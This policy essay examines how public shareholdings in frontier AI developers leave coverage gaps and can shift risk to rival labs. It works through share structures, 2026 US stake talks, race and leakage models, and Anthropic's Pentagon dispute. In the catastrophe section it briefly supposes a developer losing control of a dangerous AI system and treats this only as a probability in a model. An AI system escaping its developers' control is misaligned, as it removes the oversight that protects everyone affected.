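# Coverage gaps when a public owner controls only some frontier AI developers

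## What public ownership reaches and what it misses

Public ownership of an AI developer means that a government, a public fund or a state holding company holds shares in it on behalf of the public. States have long owned parts of oil companies, railways and banks. In 2026 officials in Washington began to talk openly about owning parts of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and several companies in China. Most of the talk was about who should get the profits. But shares can also give their holder a say in what a company does, which a public owner might use to impose a safety standard, such as outside testing before each release or a halt to training when tests find a dangerous ability.

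A shareholder can instruct only the company whose shares it holds. The coverage gap is the part of frontier development that a public owner's standards do not reach. What the owner achieves depends on the size of that gap and on how the developers in it respond once the standards start to burden the publicly owned developers.

### From a share to a safety standard

Shareholders rarely decide operational questions. They elect directors, the directors appoint a chief executive and adopt policies, and managers carry the policies out. An owner who wants outsiders to test every new model therefore needs a board majority that will require this, executives who will comply, and someone to check that they do. Where each share has one vote, a holder of more than half can elect the board it wants. A holder of 5% needs a little over 47% of all the remaining votes to win a contested board election.

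A public owner can also take a board seat, which gives it information and a say in decisions, though one director among seven can be outvoted every time. A golden share, often nominal in value, lets its holder veto specified company decisions. This is useful for blocking a release but a poor way to make a company spend more on safety research. An investor can also write conditions into its investment contract.

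Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, shows that an investor can own a large share of a developer without controlling it. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the five classes of stock in the company's filing. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together hold 49.9% of the general vote. A single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1% and no claim on profits. A public fund that bought 5% of the Class A stock would have about 2.5% of the general vote. Even if every other Class A holder voted with the fund, the founders could outvote them by agreeing among themselves. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

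*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders will largely run the company anyway, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Either way, an outside shareholder cannot push a safety policy through. Class A holders could gain slightly more influence in two cases. The founders' share follows the split of the Class A votes if most of the founders cannot agree, and it lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Even then, the Class A holders would choose only three directors.

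Amazon and Google are even further from control. According to prospectus figures cited by Zinner, they own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, all of it in Class N stock, which, unlike Class A, has no vote on general matters. The big suppliers' formal leverage comes from contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments, and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

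A public investor could copy the method and release its money only after an outside evaluator had tested a model. The more the company needs the money, the more likely it is to accept this condition. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, which reduces any single financier's leverage. But it also had roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, so it will probably need financiers again.

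Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta also have share structures that separate economic ownership from voting power. *The State Buys In* (2026), UAO's analysis for large institutional investors, calculates that a 5% government stake would rank among the top three institutional holdings at such companies but carry no control. It argues that the government would still have some influence, since a holder of that size "still has the regulator's phone". That is true, but this influence comes from the government's regulatory power, which it had before it owned any shares.

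### Two kinds of reach

Regulation applies to every firm active in a jurisdiction, whoever owns it, and a firm cannot avoid it by declining to issue shares. Public ownership covers only owned developers, meaning those whose safety conduct the public owner can direct through its shares, but it also covers their work abroad. Suppose the board of an owned developer forbids training any model above a certain capability without an outside evaluation. That rule applies in the company's data centres in Texas and in any it rents in the Gulf, but it does not bind competitors in either place.

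The line is less clear in practice, because governments can regulate with effects far beyond their borders. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide for most of June 2026, under the first US export controls on an AI model. Late that month OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before releasing its newest models, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

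The federal government owned no shares in either company, so a public stake should be judged by what it adds to the considerable influence a state already has. It might add something, because much of the pressure in June was improvised, and the executive order of 2 June only asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. A controlling owner could require more than the law does, see internal test results routinely, and keep a rule in force when a new administration loses interest in enforcing it. A 5% stake with no board seat offers little of this power.

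### Who stays outside, and what counts as leakage

The developers outside a public owner's control include domestic rivals it doesn't own and foreign labs. If the US government controlled OpenAI alone, then Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would continue to operate under whatever rules the law set. Foreign labs are outside the owner's shareholdings and, for much of what they do, outside its laws as well.

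Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. These developers may be domestic or foreign, so this group overlaps with the other two. A public owner that bought control of an open-weight developer could stop its next release but could not recall models already released.

Leakage is the movement of risky activity to developers outside a standard, caused by the standard itself, so the gaps described so far are not yet leakage. Suppose a public owner makes its developer spend three months on tests before every release. If a rival was always going to skip such tests, that gap existed before the owner bought anything. But if the rival wins the customers who would not wait, spends their money on a larger training run and shortens its own testing to exploit the delay, the extra risk is leakage. To tell the two apart, one has to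 ask what the rival would have done without the requirement.

People often confuse coverage gaps with leakage, and the difference matters for policy. A careless lab abroad proves that there is a gap, but not that a standard at home made the lab any more careless. If the gap is wide but there is no leakage, the standard does a limited amount of good, and nothing offsets it. With leakage, an increase in risk outside the standard's coverage offsets some of the reduction inside it. The leakage rate is the ratio of that increase to that reduction. In a bad case, the owner has shifted risk from a company it can watch to one it cannot.

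Developers raise the same worry themselves. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow frontier development alone. On this reading, the company would accept embedded outside evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but anything further had to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also found a claim in the filing that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI systems to improve AI systems. These statements are weak evidence of what rivals would do, because a company seeking investors has reasons to make them. But executives would probably make the same arguments to a public owner who asked them to slow down.

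### The American talks of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the federal government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), the idea came from OpenAI, whose chief executive first pitched it to the administration in early 2025. OpenAI would donate shares, at no cost to taxpayers, to seed a "Public Wealth Fund" of the kind it had outlined in April. Days before Trump spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a far larger plan, a bill to move half the stock of the biggest AI firms into a public fund.

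The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, Altman wanted every leading US developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend out of oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. The talks were early and conceptual, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress.

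Anthropic was not in talks, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Tech Times cites. In February, Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it declined to let the Pentagon use its systems without certain safety guardrails. This history suggests that the firms outside a public owner's reach are not necessarily the careless ones, since Anthropic wanted more safeguards than the government did.

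Safety hardly figured in the plans for the shares. Fortune (2026) noted in mid-June that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the equity to help fund "Trump Accounts". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* says the OpenAI proposal "stops well short of government control". Because the shares would be a gift, the government would start from OpenAI's terms and have less room to bargain over what comes with them than if it paid.

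No transfer of OpenAI shares to the government appears to have followed. Instead, companies made their own arrangements. In October Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. But it is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and its 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, are non-voting, so they give the public no say in the company's decisions. Musk promised a share of SpaceX, which now includes xAI, "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI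 backlash* (2026). Giving single shares to millions of children would not create an owner able to set a standard either.

Coverage will probably be partial. In July, the UAO analysts gave a 45% chance to a narrow non-voting or passive pilot, such as a stake in OpenAI alone, 25% to no equity deal, and 15% to a broader fund. These were one firm's guesses, and events since then have made no deal look more likely, but the low estimate for a broader fund still seems reasonable.

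The government's record elsewhere suggests the same, since it has acquired stakes company by company. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that it holds stakes in roughly 20 private firms. The best known is Intel, where officials converted federal grants into a 9.9% stake. That precedent applies only partly to AI, because a frontier developer funded by private capital has no such grants to convert. It would have to want something else from Washington, perhaps a licence or goodwill, and developers that don't want anything badly enough will keep their shares.

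### Public funds that already hold shares

Foreign states have quietly gone further than the United States in investing in frontier developers. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, took part in Anthropic's Series H, a private funding round in the spring before the company went public (GIC, 2026). Singapore's state holding company Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have also invested in such companies. All four hold minority stakes.

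At Anthropic, such a position now carries no effective vote on safety. A fund with Class A stock holds part of the 49.9% of the vote that cannot defeat the founders when they vote together, and a fund with Class N stock has no general vote. At developers that remain private, any say over safety depends on investment agreements that outsiders seldom see. Such an agreement could include a right to be consulted before a release, though it would be unusual for a financial investor to have negotiated one.

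These funds could also, in principle, give a country influence over developers it cannot regulate. Singapore's parliament has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, so owning shares is the country's most direct formal way to influence that decision. A fund can hold shares in several competing developers at once, which would narrow the coverage gap on paper. But the minority stakes that make this breadth affordable don't let the fund direct any of the companies, so for safety purposes they leave the same gap as owning no shares.

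## How a constraint on one developer changes its rivals' behaviour

A three-month testing rule that binds only the owned developer also affects its rivals. The rule makes the owned developer slower and perhaps more expensive, which gives its customers, funders and employees a reason to consider those rivals instead. Whether the total danger falls depends on how the rivals use this opportunity.

### Five channels of leakage

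When a constraint delays one developer's release, its customers are probably the first to respond. A business that uses a model through an API can often switch supplier by changing a little software, so some work goes to whichever developer releases sooner. More people then use a model that has had less testing.

Investors who expect the tests to cut the owned developer's profits can back a rival instead. The extra money would not necessarily make the rival more dangerous, because it can be spent on safety as well as on speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks) sooner, but whether it also makes a catastrophe on arrival more likely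 depends on how many firms are competing. Leakage would move money from one firm to others rather than give more to all of them, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a richer rival is more dangerous.

Staff may leave too, and take with them knowledge that no contract fully keeps in.

An owned developer's methods spread to rivals even when no staff move between them. Rivals read its papers, and they can use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). If they copy a safety technique, the standard lowers risk even at companies it does not bind, but copying a way of making models more capable helps them catch up at less cost.

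Copying can also weaken the motive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so none has a commercial reason to hurry, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this because releases come late, labs hold some research back, and foreign rivals read the findings too. If only the publicly owned developer published, it would give its findings away while its rivals went on racing each other.

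The remaining channel is the pressure to match a rival's pace. Executives who see a competitor slow down might cut their own tests to seize the lead, or they might decide that they can now take longer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the same pressure between states and warn that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing, so an American rush to beat China could provoke it into doing so.

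### Measuring leakage in a simple market

The idea of a leakage rate comes from climate policy, where economists have measured how far carbon emissions move abroad when one country restricts them. Written as a formula, it is:

leakage rate = (increase in activity or risk at uncovered developers) ÷ (reduction at covered developers)

At a rate of 0%, the rivals do not respond. At 100%, their response cancels the whole reduction, and above 100% the standard does net harm. A negative rate means that the rivals also became safer.

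In Cournot competition, a textbook model, each firm decides how much to sell and the total determines the price. Suppose a hypothetical market has three identical firms with no production costs, and the price is 12 minus total output. Selling one more unit earns a firm the price but lowers the price of all its other units. Each firm's most profitable output therefore equals the price minus its cost per unit. With no costs, each firm sells 3 units, and the price is 12 − 9 = 3.

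Now a public owner imposes a standard on one firm that adds a cost of 2 per unit and cuts the risk per unit from 1 to 0.5. The price rises to 3.5, the owned firm's output falls from 3 to 1.5, and each rival's output rises from 3 to 3.5. The two rivals together replace 1 of the 1.5 lost units, so the leakage rate for output is 67%.

That sounds worse than it is. The owned firm's risk has fallen from 3 to 0.75, because it sells less and each unit is safer, while the rivals' combined risk has risen from 6 to 7. The leakage rate for risk is therefore 44%, and total risk falls from 9 to 7.75. Covering more firms gives these results:

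| Firms covered | Output of each covered firm | Output of each uncovered firm | Total output | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | – | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A public owner that covers one developer removes 1.25 units of risk. Covering a second removes another 1.75, and a third another 2.25. Each added developer removes more risk than the last because it had been growing by taking sales from the covered ones, and because fewer uncovered developers remain to take the sales it gives up.

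The remaining reduction in risk is also easy to lose. So far, the rivals have sold more at the same risk per unit. If they also cut their testing and their risk per unit rises by 18%, total risk returns to 9.

A developer might accept a rule for everyone but resist one for itself alone, because the second would reduce its profit more. When the standard covers only one firm, that firm's profit falls from 9 to 2.25, while each rival's rises to 12.25. When it covers all three, each earns 6.25. Anthropic's stated position is that most restraint should apply across the industry, as one would expect from a firm facing similar incentives, whatever its other motives.

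The 67% depends on the model's assumptions, especially that customers see the three products as identical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a formula for Cournot outputs when products differ and costs are unequal. For three firms with one covered, the formula implies an output leakage rate of 2γ/(2 + γ), where γ measures how easily customers can substitute one product for another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The rate is 67% at γ = 1 and 40% at γ = 0.5. Adding competitors raises the rate, which is (n − 1)/n for n firms with identical products, or 83% for six firms.

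Frontier AI differs from the example in other ways. Rivals short of chips cannot expand quickly to serve new customers, so leakage would be limited at first but might grow as new data centres open. The example also assumes that the owned firm still maximises profit, which is not a given in theories of competition between public and private firms.

### When any one developer can cause the disaster

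Adding up risk per unit works for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud, but it works less well for catastrophes. If one developer losing control of a dangerous system could affect everyone, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one developer loses control.

Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing such a disaster over some period, and that the three risks are independent. The chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%. If a public owner halves the risk at one developer, that chance falls to about 23.0%, compared with 14.3% if the standard halves the risk at all three.

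Even a perfect standard at one developer would leave a 19% chance of disaster, because the two others could still cause one. Halving one developer's risk would bring no overall gain if the risk at each of the other two rose from 10% to about 12.4%. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to within two or three percentage points, so a public owner could lose the entire benefit without knowing it.

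The developers' risks may not be independent, because they use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. If all three would fail in the same circumstances, the chance of disaster is 10% to begin with, and making one developer safer doesn't lower it while the others continue as before. But a safety technique that fixes a shared fault could lower everyone's risk if the owned developer published it and the others adopted it.

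### Why developers race

The 12.4% figure was an assumption about how rivals might respond. Explaining why they would cut precautions requires a model of their incentives. The best-known one is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

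A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The cut makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time in a race of n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), as long as this is below 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and three teams at one third, so adding the third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Halving the enmity in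 the three-team race lowers it to 33%.

More information about capabilities increases the danger in many cases. If the three teams at full enmity know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 75%. The strongest team always wins such a race, but its safety level is only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took any more precautions, the second team would have an incentive to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

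The model does not include a team that an owner has bound to full safety, but its payoffs allow the calculation. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities and the owner binds the leader, the second team can win by cutting its own safety only to just under 1 − Δ, where Δ is the leader's capability lead. In a close race, with Δ = 0.1, binding the leader lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to about 10%, although the owned team loses. With Δ = 0.8, it raises the chance from 20% to about 80%, because the second team has to take far greater risks to win than the leader would have taken to stay ahead.

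Binding the weaker team can also help in a larger race. If the owner binds the runner-up, the leader no longer has to worry that the runner-up will undercut it, and can take precautions up to its lead over the third team divided by e. The benefit shrinks when the unbound teams are closely matched, since they still push one another to take fewer precautions. The effect of an owner's standard therefore depends on where the owned developer ranks and how closely matched the others are.

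The model has only one prize and one decision. It leaves out sales before the finish and any response by developers who see a rival slow down.

### When caution meets caution

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask when two firms would actually stop.

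In this model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while further development brings a growing chance that both firms lose everything. If the danger is low compared with the profits from progress, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but if the danger is high, it wants to stop provided that its rival also stops. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% but carries a 5% chance of disaster. The expected loss is larger than the gain, so the firm's only reason to continue is that its rival might not stop.

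When firms can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop at the critical point. Each knows that if it halts, its rival will notice and, as the only firm still advancing, will find it best to halt too. If news of a halt takes long enough to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Too little trust has the same result, since a firm that thinks its rival will never stop sees no point in stopping first. Better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has already stopped.

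A public owner can make a halt in training more credible than a company's own promise, because it can show rivals that training has really stopped and that a new chief executive cannot quietly restart it. But a rival will be persuaded to slow down only if it believes that the danger is high and that a disaster would ruin it too. A rival that thinks the risk is exaggerated will welcome the pause and take the owned developer's customers. Rivals also have little selfish reason to match the owned developer's caution about harms that fall mostly on outsiders, such as fraud or cyberattacks on other companies.

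In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, so neither has to stop development for good. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the hazard is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on expectations. At high levels, racing is no longer stable. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing.

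In the pacing outcome, only the leader waits, and a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A publicly owned leader that pauses should therefore expect rivals to close the gap before they slow down, and should not take this as proof that restraint has failed. Hidden progress is more of a problem, because firms that can conceal their internal models for longer can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The threat of a future race can also keep both sides restrained. A public owner gives up that threat if its standard applies whatever rivals do, which is an argument for conditions that loosen if others do not follow.

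Gan uses illustrative numbers to compare one cautious lab with a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab weighs only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself, and finishing early improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

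If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, so leakage is negative here. But the industry gets much less than the full benefit of a common rule. Gan adds that rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided and may not reinforce restraint at all. The 75% figure is an assumption from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than the levels.

The kind of standard also matters. In the model, requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,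 summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An owner who required more testing at one developer, but let it race between tests, would also be adding safety measures without limiting speed.

### An experimental race

All of these models assume that firms calculate correctly, but people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a race game. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The game is derived from the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where firms that skip safety precautions move faster but risk a setback.

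Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

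A setback could wipe out the winner's earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and behaviour in the 60% and 90% groups was almost identical.

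The interesting findings came from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after it had chosen Safe. The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. It appears when both players had just chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). In the type of regression originally planned, even the effect of the rival's previous move narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

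If the pattern is real, an owned developer that visibly chooses safety might make its rivals less likely to cut corners, since players tended to answer Safe with Safe. But it would also take a smaller loss of position for the developer's own executives to start asking the owner to loosen the constraint. However, no player in the game had an owner, and the data cannot show that one move caused the next. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would also hurt rivals and everyone else. Playing online for points is also very different from sitting on a board that must decide whether to release a model. The experiment gives a reason to watch how developers respond to one another, but hardly any basis for estimating a leakage rate.

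### Standards on one link of a supply chain

A partial standard can also fail without any rival, because of how companies that work together divide the safety effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Both spend money on safety and share the revenue. A regulator then sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist's finished product.

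In the example, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the general-purpose developer and the specialist split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. When the regulator requires 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the general-purpose developer can see that the specialist will have to reach that level in any case, so it spends nothing on safety. The specialist does all the safety work, barely makes a profit, and stops at 0.49. The product is therefore less safe than it was without regulation, and the general-purpose developer keeps the money it saved.

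Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists in their basic model whenever both companies get some of the revenue. Suitable floors for both companies avoid the problem and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

In an October 2026 paper, Tsoy disputes how general this result is. Tsoy analyses one model provider and several competing firms that use its model, and bases the benefits of safety spending on how errors decline with more training data. In this setup, minimum standards on either the provider or the firms never reduce the combined investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to simplified safety costs and the lack of explicit competition and bargaining between companies. Strict standards still cut profits, however, and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

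The backfiring result therefore shows that a weak standard on one company in the supply chain can reduce safety, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen. Both papers concern suppliers and users of a model, not rival developers, so neither predicts what Google would do if a public owner constrained OpenAI. They matter more to a public fund that owns shares in a company building on someone else's model. That fund should check whether its safety demands are adding to the supplier's precautions or leading the supplier to drop them.

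## Whether owned developers lead on safety or lose ground

A publicly owned developer held to a stricter standard may lose sales to its rivals. But some precautions make a product better or its developer more trusted, and a public owner can bring money and customers that a private shareholder would not. No public owner is known to have imposed a safety standard on a frontier developer, so nobody can check directly which effect is larger. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic twice faced a constraint that its rivals did not.

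### What caution costs and what it might earn

Holding back a model for safety can delay sales. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Mythos model only to selected organisations because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Anthropic could not sell its best model to most of its customers until the public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

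In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, to block many harmless ones too, knowing this would frustrate users. Later it promised the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Chips used for that work cannot train the next model at the same time. If developers use each model to help build its successor, delaying one release also delays the next.

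A public owner with a strict standard would probably add to all of these costs. It could also make its developer refuse whole lines of business, such as surveillance.

Safety could help owned developers win customers. A bank that lets a model act on its records has reason to pay more for one that is less likely to leak or corrupt them, provided it can tell which model that is. A safety standard that the public owner enforces and outsiders check would help the bank tell, because it is easier to believe than a company's advertising.

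Accidents also cost money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied US nuclear plants that regulated utilities had sold to independent power producers, and found no sign that safety suffered, although the plants generated more power. A reactor earns nothing when it is broken, so its operator has a financial reason to maintain it. AI developers have a similar incentive only for some failures. A developer loses customers if its coding agent is unreliable, but its sales may barely change if its model helps someone design a virus.

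A public owner can also tolerate several bad years if politicians allow it, while a listed company that loses customers for a quarter faces a falling share price. The state is also a large customer and can promise to buy from the developer it owns.

Rivals sometimes copy a standard that starts at one developer. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic had no power over either company, so this is good evidence that a standard can spread by example. It is weaker evidence that rivals will copy each other's conduct, because a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model.

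### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sold Claude to the US military, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion.

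Trump then ordered federal agencies to sever ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Altman had already announced, on the night of 27 February, an agreement to run OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so it is unclear how much less cautious OpenAI's terms were than Anthropic's.

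Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. For these workflows, Anthropic's refusal seems to have affected which supplier the military used far more than how much AI it used.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily barred the administration from enforcing its ban. In April the appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force. As a result, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts but could work for other agencies, and contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

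The final rulings split the same way. In August, Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

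The majority's reasoning complicates the idea that caution earns trust, because this customer saw a safeguard under the supplier's control as a reason not to rely on the model. A hospital may see a safeguard as a reason to trust a model.

Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That loss is hardly visible in its total sales. Its Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth $200 million (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026, so the contract would have been about 1.4% of it even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year.

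Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's revenue run rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and over $47 billion by late May. Sales had grown by more than half in the weeks before the dispute, and then grew by between a third and three-fifths from one figure to the next. The dispute did not stop this growth or obviously cause it, and sales might have grown even faster without the label.

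Anthropic also gained ground on OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 19.5% of these businesses paid for Anthropic in January and 35.9% paid for OpenAI. By April, 34.4% paid for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Some of these customers may have admired Anthropic's stand, but its coding tool, Claude Code, was growing quickly anyway.

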